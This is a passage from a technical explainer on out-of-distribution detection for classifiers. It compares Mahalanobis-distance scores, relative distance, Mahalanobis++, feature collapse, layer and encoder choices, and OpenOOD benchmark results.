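The constant is the same for every input and every class, so it doesn't affect the ranking. An input therefore gets a high anomaly score when it fits no single class much better than it fits the training data as a whole. Ren and some of the same colleagues had earlier used a similar ratio for generative models, whose raw likelihoods can also fail to detect OOD inputs. The idea doesn't depend on normal distributions. When Ren and colleagues replaced them with a more flexible density model, the AUROC on CIFAR still rose, from 76.1%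 to 78.3%.

On its own, the distance that ignores classes was barely better than chance at this task, with an AUROC of 52.9%. It helps only when subtracted from the class-based distance.

### How general the fix is

Ren and colleagues ran near-OOD tests on images, text and DNA. The text test, CLINC, consists of requests to a virtual assistant, some of which fall outside everything it supports. In the DNA test, the classifier learned ten classes of bacteria and the OOD sequences came from 60 others. The table gives AUROC, with the softmax score where the network had been trained to classify:

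| Test | Network | Plain distance | Relative distance | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| DNA | trained from scratch | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | pretrained ViT | 67.2% | 79.9% | – |
| CLINC | pretrained BERT | 75.5% | 92.0% | – |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | fine-tuned ViT | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| CLINC | fine-tuned BERT | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
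| DNA | fine-tuned BERT-style model | 55.9% | 72.0% | 72.0% |

BERT is an early language model from Google. "Pretrained" means the network had learned from a large general dataset, and "fine-tuned" means it had then trained on the labelled normal data.

The relative distance did much better than the plain distance on the pretrained networks. After fine-tuning, the plain distance did slightly better on CIFAR and CLINC. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the labels removes most of the features that don't distinguish the classes, leaving little to subtract. On the networks trained from scratch, the relative distance was only a little better than softmax, the simplest score, so the fix mostly brought the distance up to softmax's level.

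The exception was DNA, where the plain distance stayed poor after fine-tuning. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the from-scratch network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The AUROC of the relative distance rose with accuracy. A team that retrains its classifier therefore needs to test the monitor again, even if the new classifier is more accurate.

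These 2021 results are now history, and the networks are small by current standards. A newer comparison finds much the same pattern, with one large exception. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, used ImageNet as the normal data and the hand-checked NINCO images as one of the OOD sets. With thresholds that accept 95% of normal images, the shares of NINCO images missed were:

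| Network | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| ViT before fine-tuning on ImageNet | 64.1% | 45.1% |
| ViT after fine-tuning on ImageNet | 40.5% | 42.5% |
| DINOv2 | 42.4% | 57.7% |

DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, so by the 2021 explanation it should have gained from the relative distance, but its miss rate rose by 15 points. Knowing whether a network has been fine-tuned is therefore a useful hint about which distance to use, but it can't replace a test on near-OOD data.

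The relative distance is still used for suitable problems. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) uses it to measure how closely road images with artificial adverse conditions resemble real ones. Both kinds of image show similar roads and layouts, which can dominate the plain distance.

### Keeping only some of the directions

If the leading 120 directions carry the signal, one alternative is to drop the others. Ren and colleagues tried this on CIFAR, adding directions one at a time from the largest variance down. The AUROC peaked at 79.7% with 76 directions, close to the relative distance's score, and fell as they added more. But they found the best number by testing every option on the OOD data. Operators can't do this for shifts they haven't seen, whereas the relative distance doesn't require them to choose a number of directions.

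In other networks, the low-variance directions are the useful ones. Janiak and colleagues repeated the distance calculation with only the leading or only the trailing directions, and the ViT without ImageNet fine-tuning did best mainly with the trailing ones. *MaRS* (2026) reports a similar result on medical images. It removed the main structure of the features, then measured how far the OOD images deviated in each remaining direction, relative to normal variation. This relative deviation was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones.

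A small deviation can be informative in a direction where normal inputs hardly vary, and the Mahalanobis distance is designed to detect it by dividing by the variance. Dropping the lowest-variance directions would discard that signal. However, no reweighting can recover a difference that the features never encoded. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) adds that the small constant often added to the variances limits how much weight the lowest-variance directions can get.

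### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

The plain distance also depends on the assumptions that the training features of each class follow a normal distribution and that every class has the same covariance. Müller and Hein found that many networks violate both assumptions, and that the length of the feature vector is a strong sign of these violations.

If features with hundreds of dimensions followed a normal distribution, almost all the vectors in a class would have nearly the same length, because a sum of many independent terms varies little compared with its size. In the 768-direction example, the total was 768 with a spread of only 39.

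Müller and Hein checked this on SwinV2-B, a network with 1,024 features and 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The lengths of its feature vectors varied far more than the fitted distributions predicted, both between and within classes.

As a result, the anomaly score partly measured length. Images with long feature vectors got high scores and those with short ones got low scores, whether or not they were OOD. To isolate the effect, Müller and Hein rescaled the features of the NINCO images and left the normal images alone. The monitor caught every OOD image when they doubled the lengths and missed every one when they halved them. It still missed them all at a length of zero, where all the rescaled images have the same features.

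This can make a monitor miss even far-OOD inputs that look very different from the training data. Images of a single colour, such as black, often produce weak activations and so short feature vectors. In a test on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, the plain distance missed at least 10% of the images in 10 kinds with SwinV2-B and in 14 kinds with a version of ViT.

Something similar may explain an odd result with brain recordings. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that the Mahalanobis distance outperformed scores based on the network's predictions for several changes to the signal, such as shuffling the channels. But on recordings that had gone through a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves, its AUROC was below 50%, worse than random guessing. This means the filtered recordings tended to look more normal than the unfiltered ones.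 Shorter feature vectors would produce this result, but so could other changes.

Mahalanobis++ removes length from the calculation. It divides each feature vector by its own length before doing anything else:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert_2}$$

For example, dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), and dividing (6, 8) by its length, 10, gives the same vector. The monitor computes the class means and covariance from these normalised features, and normalises the features of every new input in the same way. The classifier doesn't change.

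Normalising made the features of most networks closer to a normal distribution and the spread of the classes more alike. For SwinV2-B, a measure of how far the variances of individual classes depart from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. False alarms were also spread over more classes. With 5% of ordinary ImageNet images flagged, they came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634 before normalising.

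For SwinV2-B, the share of NINCO images missed fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein then tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD datasets, again accepting 95% of normal images. The average miss rates were:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | All five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 62.5% | 29.1% | 42.5% |
| Relative distance | 58.8% | 30.5% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.9% | 23.0% | 34.9% |
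| Relative distance, normalised | 53.3% | 29.3% | 38.9% |

Mahalanobis++ had the best average in every column and beat the plain distance on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were ViTs trained with the augreg recipe, and their feature lengths already varied little. Normalising raised the share of NINCO images that one of them missed from 31.3% to 35.7%. SwinV2-B also missed 31.3%, but with normalising.

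The relative distance missed fewer near-OOD inputs, as its designers intended, but slightly more far-OOD inputs. One likely reason is that subtraction can remove a real signal. If an input is 20 standard deviations from normal in a direction that all the classes share, both distances increase by about 400 and their difference stays near zero. The plain distance would flag that input almost every time.

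Even with Mahalanobis++, the monitors missed more than half of the near-OOD images. Normalising corrects for length, but the score still sums over every direction, so a shift in a few of them can barely change the total.

### Choosing between the corrections

The ranking of these methods depends on the networks tested. On NINCO, the 44 networks of Müller and Hein missed an average of 42.9% with Mahalanobis++ and 49.2% with the relative distance. The 21 networks of Janiak and colleagues missed an average of 45.0% with Mahalanobis++ and 42.8% with the relative distance. This second set included several networks without ImageNet fine-tuning, most of which gained a lot from the relative distance.

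Janiak and colleagues also vary the amount of normalisation. They divide each feature vector by its length raised to a power $\beta$, so $\beta = 0$ gives the plain distance and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length.

Operators don't have the OOD data in advance, so the method chooses $\beta$ from the geometry of the normal features alone. Averaged over the five datasets, the plain distance had a miss rate of 40.4%. Ordinary normalisation, as in Mahalanobis++, reduced this to 37.6%, and the new method reduced it only slightly further, to 37.2%.

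*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) builds on Mahalanobis++. The standard procedure computes an input's distance to every class but keeps only the smallest. Kim and Yoon noticed that normal inputs tend to be close to one class and far from all the others, while OOD inputs are more often moderately far from every class. The distances therefore vary less for OOD inputs, so *MahaVar* adds their variance to the score.

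It outperformed the other Mahalanobis methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for both near-OOD and far-OOD data. The theory behind it assumes that the class means are all equally far apart, which is impossible for ImageNet's 1,000 classes in ViT-B's 768 dimensions. In networks like this, the variance separates normal and OOD inputs less clearly.

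## Choosing the features, and whether they can be enough

A scoring formula can only use differences that the features preserve. Training a classifier pushes the network to preserve whatever separates the known classes, but not other differences. If wolves differ from huskies in some way that never helps tell dog breeds apart, the network may give both the same features, and then no formula can separate them.

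### Information that training discards

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives a very small example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from a little noise, so the best possible classifier uses $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$.

Now suppose the classifier receives (1, 1000). The second value is 1,000 standard deviations from its mean, but the classifier treats this input exactly like (1, 0). If the network's features carry only $x_1$, a monitor that uses them gives (1, 1000) a normal score.

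Whether this counts as a miss depends on what $x_2$ stands for. If it is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about it, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training data look the same in both cases, so only the person who specifies the monitor can decide.

The paper uses the term "feature collapse" for mapping OOD inputs to the same features as normal ones. Its remedy is an extra penalty during training:

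$$\lambda\left[\left\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \right\rVert_2^2 - 1\right]^2$$

$K_c$ measures how close the input's features are to the centre of class $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows if these closeness values change too quickly or too slowly as the input changes. A limit on fast changes alone doesn't work, because a network that gives every input the same features would satisfy it.

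The penalty helped in experiments, but van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative. The penalty controls the overall size of the response, so in principle a network could respond strongly to $x_1$ and not respond to $x_2$. It can also reduce accuracy, since it makes the network represent changes that may be unrelated to the label.

### Collapse when all the training images look alike

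The problem should be worst when the training data come from a single domain, such as microscope slides from one type of scanner. Every class then shares the same colours, textures and lighting, so these don't help to separate the classes. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) uses information theory to argue that, in the ideal case, the features keep no information about the domain. A monitor that uses such features to check tissue slides could then fail to flag a photograph of a street.

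The same team measured the effect in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, which calls it domain-sensitivity collapse. The main measurement is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the features really vary:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of the total variance in direction $i$. If five directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is 5, however many features the network has.

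The network, a ResNet-50, has 2,048 features. On six of eight single-domain datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. With six types of colon tissue, for example, it was 5.2. The other two datasets, photographs of rocks and of waste, vary a lot within each class, and their effective ranks were about 62 and 13 times the number of classes.

The paper also proves a bound on nearest-neighbour scores. Suppose normal and OOD images differ by at most $\varepsilon$ within the class directions, and both have almost nothing outside them, with a mean squared length of at most $\tau^2$. Then

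$$W_1(S_{\text{ID}}, S_{\text{OOD}}) \le \varepsilon + 4\tau^2$$

$W_1$ is the average amount by which the scores of one group would have to move to match the other group's. When $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ are small, the two sets of scores are nearly the same. The Mahalanobis distance has much the same problem because of the small constant added to the variances.

The theorem limits only the absolute size of the gap, and a tiny gap can still be useful if normal scores vary even less. The paper presents its bounds as a diagnosis and doesn't claim to rule out a scoring rule that could recover the signal. Its measurements suggest that some signal survives. In 28 of 30 tests on the six collapsed datasets, OOD images had, on average, more of their length outside the class directions than normal images did.

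Starting from a better network doesn't prevent the collapse. DINOv2's effective rank fell during fine-tuning on single-domain data, and its detection errors tended to rise.

Their remedy, teacher-guided training, uses a frozen copy of DINOv2 as a teacher:

1. Run each training image through the teacher and record its features.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class means, leaving mostly information about style, texture and image source.
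3. Train the classifier on its usual labels, and also train a small extra output to predict what remains of the teacher's features.
4. Discard the teacher and the extra output before deployment.

The deployed classifier therefore runs as fast as before. The effective rank rose from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue and from 4.5 to 47.0 on yoga poses. The next table shows false-alarm rates for the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the eight datasets, with thresholds set to catch 95% of OOD images. Random scores would give a false-alarm rate of 95%.

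| Features | Images from another domain | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| Frozen DINOv2 teacher alone | 1.1% | 81.2% |

Teacher-guided training removed almost half of the false alarms for other domains, but only about a sixth of those for new classes. A 59% false-alarm rate is useless in practice, and the paper calls detecting new classes largely unsolved. The gap is wider for the teacher itself, which separates a satellite image from a tissue slide almost perfectly but barely separates a new type of tissue from the known ones.

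How tightly features cluster by class is not a reliable sign of how well they will expose outsiders. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each image's features towards its class centre, made detection worse. On the eight single-domain datasets, a contrastive method that pulls images of the same class together also did worse than ordinary training when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment in which stronger collapse of each class's features helped detection.

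### Are classifier features the wrong place to look?

Li and colleagues make the most general argument against these monitors. A feature-based score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. A score based on the output probabilities measures how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source, and the paper argues that small changes to the scores can't fix this.

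In one experiment, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) classifies them with 95% accuracy. The team then shows it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlap with the cats'. When the Mahalanobis distance is used to detect the dogs as novel, its AUROC is 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

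To find out how much of the problem lies in the features and how much in the score, the team trained an "oracle" on four ImageNet networks. This is a linear classifier that learns from the features of both normal and OOD images, so it has information that no real monitor would have. They divided the errors of the Mahalanobis distance into two main parts:

- **Indistinguishable features:** the oracle also fails to separate the images, which suggests that the features don't contain the difference.
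- **Irrelevant features:** the features contain the difference, but the distance also counts many directions that don't help.

To estimate the second part, they computed the main directions of variation in the combined normal and OOD features and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

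Choosing the directions this way requires the OOD images, and the choice doesn't transfer to other kinds of OOD images. With one ViT, the best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD, a set of new object classes, improved detection on that set but made it much worse on textures and on plant and animal photographs. The relative Mahalanobis distance uses only normal data to discount unhelpful directions, but it gave little or no improvement on the ViTs.

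Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with other data. One test used 77 numbers that describe how a document classifier's features change when parts of the network are switched off. With each of four document types held out in turn, a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples had an AUROC of 96% to 99%, while the Mahalanobis distance on the same numbers had 82% to 91%. The title's "not detectable" is therefore too strong for these cases, but the monitor did not use a good deal of the available signal.

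Larger networks reduce both kinds of error, but slowly. Li and colleagues tested 12 models, up to the largest DINOv2, ViT-G/14. Even with that model's features, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD (100% minus its AUROC) was more than 5%. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any feature-based method, but that is strictly true only for a linear oracle. A more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining images. The larger practical problem is that the best of six real scores still performed well below the oracle.

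### Ambiguous images and attempted fixes

Scores based on the output can also fail, because a classifier can be unsure about a normal image and sure about a foreign one. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits. When all the normal images were of this kind, the scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. ImageNet classifiers were also often confident about images of stripes, and the scores did no better than chance at detecting them.

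Li and colleagues go through the usual fixes:

- Combining feature and output scores helped with textures, but not consistently on other data.
- Measuring uncertainty about the network's parameters works less well as training data increase. With unlimited data that uncertainty would vanish, although OOD inputs would still exist.
- Training the network to be unsure about a set of outliers improved the detection of most new classes. However, it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which the classifier should handle.
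- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things similar to its training examples. A network learned keyboards and porcupines as normal classes, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.

These experiments support the paper's main point that a monitor needs some information about what it should catch, but they don't show that classifier features are useless. A monitor with an AUROC of 85% may still be worth having, even though it measures something slightly different from what it is meant to detect.

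### Why a better density model can detect worse

Another option is to drop the classifier and model the density of normal data, $p(x)$, directly. An input with a low density would then count as OOD. But the chance that an input is OOD depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

A perfect model of normal data supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio between out-of-distribution (OOD) and normal data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal data centred on 0 and OOD data centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Their density model is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and an adjustable centre.

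The most accurate model has its centre at 0. It scores 2 and −2 as equally suspicious, and its AUROC is about 86%. A model centred at −3 describes the normal data very badly, but it scores larger values as more suspicious over nearly the whole range of the data. This raises the AUROC to 92%, the best possible here.

The gain comes from knowing where the OOD data are. If they were centred on −2 instead, the accurate model would still score 86%, but the shifted one would drop to about 8%. The example shows that a good fit to normal data is weak evidence of how well a model will detect a particular shift. It isn't a reason for builders to use bad density models.

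The same thing happens with real features. The Mahalanobis distance amounts to a density model with one Gaussian per class. Li and colleagues gradually replaced its covariance matrix, computed from a ResNet-50's features on ImageNet, with one that treats every direction alike. The model fitted normal images less and less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

Too much detail can also hurt. Imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common overall. If each breed within a species is equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that learns these frequencies will assign every dog a probability 100 times lower than every cat. This difference doesn't help detect a new animal, such as a horse. The model should represent only "dog" and "cat", but choosing that level of detail again requires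 deciding what counts as new.

### The case for better features

Pretraining on varied data helps, and Li and colleagues agree. In one of their tests, the monitor used the largest logit as its score and accepted 95% of normal images. It missed 80% of ImageNet-OOD images with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 45% with the largest DINOv2 model. More varied training encourages the network to keep distinctions that the final task doesn't need.

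Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They tested 59 combinations of network and task, using frozen features and no class labels. One detector measures the Mahalanobis distance from a single mean. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the normal features and measures how typical a new input is.

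With CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as near-OOD, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3% on features from DINOv3-L, a successor to DINOv2. This is about as good as the fine-tuned networks of 2021 and not far below the 96% that Fort and colleagues scored by eye. The two detectors did about equally well on the strongest networks, but on smaller or older ones, the better detector varied by dataset.

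This seems to conflict with the frozen DINOv2 teacher's 81% false-alarm rate on new classes, but the tasks and networks are quite different. The CIFAR classes are everyday things like cats and ships. A network pretrained on a huge, varied image collection has presumably learned to separate them. The single-domain tests required a small version of DINOv2 to separate types of kidney tissue, land use or rock. The CIFAR result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that good general features will be enough for a specialised application.

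Pretraining can also make a test easier than it looks. In a comparison of 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that detection on ImageNet-OOD was much better in those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their ordinary accuracy was hardly different. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had trained on the supposedly new classes. This helps operators if the same classes turn up in use, but the test doesn't measure how well the monitor handles things the network has never seen, even in pretraining.

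### Training recipes and the choice of score

The training recipe matters even when the architecture and training images stay the same. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. The versions differed in features such as image augmentation, training schedule and the use of adversarial examples. The eight OOD sets ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

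Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to the original recipe's 76.2%, then declined slightly. The decline is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.08, so it is safer to conclude only that further accuracy gains don't reliably improve detection, although researchers often assume they do. Recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend training images, compressed the features and increased the overlap between normal and OOD images.

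The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than the choice of either one alone. Without the near-OOD sets, the pairing explained 33%, presumably because all the detectors struggle on near-OOD data and so differ less there.

Some detectors, such as SCALE and ReAct, adjust the network's activations before scoring. They did very well on networks trained with the original recipe, which their developers probably used, but were sometimes mediocre on others. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers, lost only 1.7 percentage points on average when the recipe changed. For heavily customised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend steadier detectors like GRAM, including nearest-neighbour and relative Mahalanobis scores.

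They also checked whether the detectors merely find images that the classifier gets wrong:

| Score | OOD vs correctly classified images | OOD vs misclassified images | Correct vs misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

Measured by AUROC, GRAM detects new images equally well whether or not the classifier classifies the normal ones correctly, but it can't detect the classifier's mistakes on normal images at all. The softmax score is good at detecting those mistakes but often confuses them with novelty. A builder who wants to catch both novelty and mistakes would need more than GRAM.

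Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores and also found that the best one depends on the features and the size of the shift. On VGG-13, an older convolutional network, scores computed from the logits, such as the energy score, did best on near-OOD data. Scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. On fine-tuned ViTs, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the normal data.

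They then tried to choose scores without any OOD data. They measured how tightly each class clusters, how evenly the class means are spread, and how closely those means align with the final layer's weights. They trained a simple model on these measurements from VGG-13 to predict a shortlist of about eight scores, then tested it on ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The table shows how much worse the best score on the shortlist did than the best of all 22 on the paper's error measure, so lower is better.

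| Choice | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest single score, used every time | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The prediction clearly contains some information, but comparing a list of eight scores with a single score makes the prediction look better than it is. Any list of eight has eight chances to include a good score, so even a random list does better than the strongest single score. A builder would still have to pick one score from the list or combine them. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned ViTs, the predicted shortlist was about as good as a random one.

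### The "Invisible Gorilla" effect

Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect because they resemble the normal data. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a case where resemblance makes detection easier. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

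The main tests used a network that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. It trained on images without ink marks or colour charts, and the monitor had to flag images that contained them. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Across seven benchmarks, most of the 40 detection methods did worse when the artefact's colour differed from that of the region the classifier relies on.

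Red and black marks might differ in ways other than colour, so the team recoloured the charts digitally and saw the same pattern. A test on chest X-rays gives better evidence of the cause. The network learned to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright in these images, and the OOD images had a small square added at a random position. The AUROC was on average 6.3% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. When the team darkened the heart in every training image and retrained the network, the AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for bright squares.

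On the skin images, the average drop was 7.1 percentage points for feature-based methods and 1.5 for methods based mainly on the classifier's output. The output-based methods had less room to drop because they detected little to begin with. On lesion-coloured charts, 10 of the 13 output-based methods had an AUROC below 66%, while 11 of the 17 feature-based methods were above 85%.

Anthony and colleagues suggest that the artefacts' colour mostly affects directions in which normal features already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so it gives a large colour change little weight. The correlation between a direction's variance and its sensitivity to colour was moderate, at 0.47.

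As a remedy, they removed the five directions that best separated lesion-coloured charts from the others. This noticeably narrowed the gap on ink marks for several feature-based methods. The remedy needs labelled examples of artefacts, but the directions found with charts transferred to ink, unlike the directions that Li and colleagues selected for whole datasets. Random colour changes during training were less reliable, narrowing the gap for some methods and widening it for others. Strong changes also lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

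The missed artefacts matter because the classifier's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on images with black ink and by 20 on those with purple ink. A builder should so test the monitor on artefacts of several colours and brightness levels, including artefacts that look nothing like the object of interest.

### Pretrained or fine-tuned features

Fine-tuning on the normal classes can greatly improve near-OOD detection, as it did for the plain Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR, but it can also remove useful information. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2 was a strong detector without fine-tuning, and better than CLIP at fine distinctions. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four OOD datasets.

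A reasonable default is to keep both the pretrained and fine-tuned networks and test the monitor on features from each. If the training data come from a narrow domain, the effective rank of the features is a useful warning sign that takes little compute. A value close to the number of classes suggests that the features encode little besides class.

The test needs near-OOD data, which a builder can create by holding out a few known classes. The held-out classes must be missing from both the classifier's training data and the monitor's reference data. Balachandran describes a test in which memos counted as OOD even though both datasets included them. The monitor's AUROC was 32.6%, far worse than guessing. After he removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

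### Which layers to use

The last layer before the output is usually the best single layer to use. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested individual layers in several architectures, and in most of them the best layer was at or near the end. Replacing the last layer with an earlier one gave small and inconsistent gains at best, so the paper looks at combinations of layers that always include the last one.

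Earlier layers may be more useful for specialised images. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found that the most informative depth in a medical model varied with the type of scan. Its method selects a combination of layers using only their scores on normal images, so it needs no OOD examples. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best layer for one artefact was the worst for another. This favours combining a few layers over searching for a single best one, especially when the builder can't predict the artefacts.

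### A separate encoder for the monitor

The monitor can have its own encoder, a second network that only turns inputs into features, instead of using the classifier's features. In the single-domain results, a frozen DINOv2 model detected foreign domains almost perfectly, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1% against 25.6% for the classifier's own features. But it did worse than the classifier on new classes within the domain.

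A monitor for a tissue classifier could use a separate encoder to reject street photographs and images from the wrong kind of microscope, and a score on the classifier's features to look for new tissue types. Each score needs its own threshold. The separate encoder can't reveal that the classifier has processed a normal image badly, because it doesn't receive the classifier's features.

Running a second network takes time, but if the system already uses a large frozen model, the monitor can read that model's features with little extra computation. Barkley and colleagues added ReSCOPED to Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, and it took 5.4 milliseconds per input on a single consumer graphics card.

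## Testing a monitor on images

After choosing the features and the score, builders need to know how well the monitor detects shifts of different sizes. For image classifiers, researchers often use the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark with ImageNet as the normal data. Good monitors now reach an AUROC of about 80% on its near-OOD images and 93% or more on its far-OOD images. Both figures need careful reading because many of the OOD images contain normal objects, and a monitor fitted to some OOD datasets can do much worse on a new one.

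### The ImageNet test in OpenOOD v1.5

The normal test data are 45,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. *OpenOOD v1.5* pairs them with five foreign datasets:

- SSB-hard (near) takes categories from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, that lie close to the ImageNet classes in a hierarchy of word meanings.
- NINCO (near) has hand-checked photographs from 64 classes chosen to be difficult.
- iNaturalist (far) shows plants from 110 species.
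- Textures (far) shows 47 kinds of pattern, such as stripes.
- OpenImage-O (far) has varied photographs that human labellers judged to be outside the ImageNet classes.

The benchmark fixes the images, the splits and the measures, and most papers attach their detectors to the same few public classifiers without retraining them. Differences in the results therefore come mainly from the scores. The benchmark also supplies a separate 5,000 normal images and 1,763 images set aside from OpenImage-O for choosing settings. Several earlier papers had used the test images for this. A related flaw in the first version of OpenOOD was that some of the foreign images for training came from the same categories as the test images, so a detector could simply learn to recognise those categories.

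The benchmark's developers classed the CIFAR test sets as near or far by their content. This is hard to do for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost any photograph resembles one of them, so they grouped the ImageNet sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors therefore do worse on the near ImageNet sets partly because the sets were grouped that way, and the CIFAR results are better evidence that resemblance itself makes detection difficult.

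OpenOOD v1.5 counts OOD images as positive, so its FPR95 is a false-alarm rate.

The benchmark also has a "full-spectrum" version, which adds altered pictures of the normal classes and counts them as normal. A monitor must accept a blurred picture of a dog, for example, and still reject a picture of a new animal. Every detector tested did considerably worse on this version.

### Current near and far results

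Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, ran 18 detectors on this test. The table gives the AUROC of five of them on two common classifiers:

| Detector | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 73.5% | 86.0% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 73.9% | 90.7% | 68.6% | 90.3% |
| Relative distance | 80.0% | 92.6% | 76.7% | 86.2% |
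| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9% | 93.3% | 74.7% | 95.1% |
| ASH | 53.2% | 51.6% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

On ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ beats the softmax score by 10 points on far-OOD images but is 1 point worse on near-OOD images. At least on this network, a decade of work on scores has helped much more with far-OOD images, which are easier to detect.

The gap looks larger at a fixed detection rate. With ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis++ has to flag 25% of normal images to catch 95% of far-OOD images. To catch 95% of near-OOD images, it has to flag 66% of normal images, a false alarm rate that few operators could work with.

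ASH, like SCALE and ReAct, adjusts the network's activations before scoring. It has the best results in the table on ResNet-50 but is barely better than guessing on ViT-B/16.

### Measuring distance along a few directions per class

Shin and Kim trace the gap to the features characteristic of each class. A far-OOD image mostly fails to activate the characteristic features of its predicted class, so an overall measure of its features looks unusual. A near-OOD image activates them much as a normal image does. For example, a wolf classified as a husky might have the usual husky values for fur, ears and muzzle, and differ only in how these values combine.

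Their remedy, PLUS, leaves the classifier and the existing detector unchanged and adds a second distance:

1. Scale every training feature vector to length 1, and train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors. This is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, here 6,144, and rebuilds each vector from at most 32 of them.
2. For each class, keep the 16 directions that are most active on average over its training images. The set has to be the same for the whole class, because even two images of one class share few active directions.
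3. Convert the 16 directions into perpendicular axes, and record the mean and covariance of the class along them.
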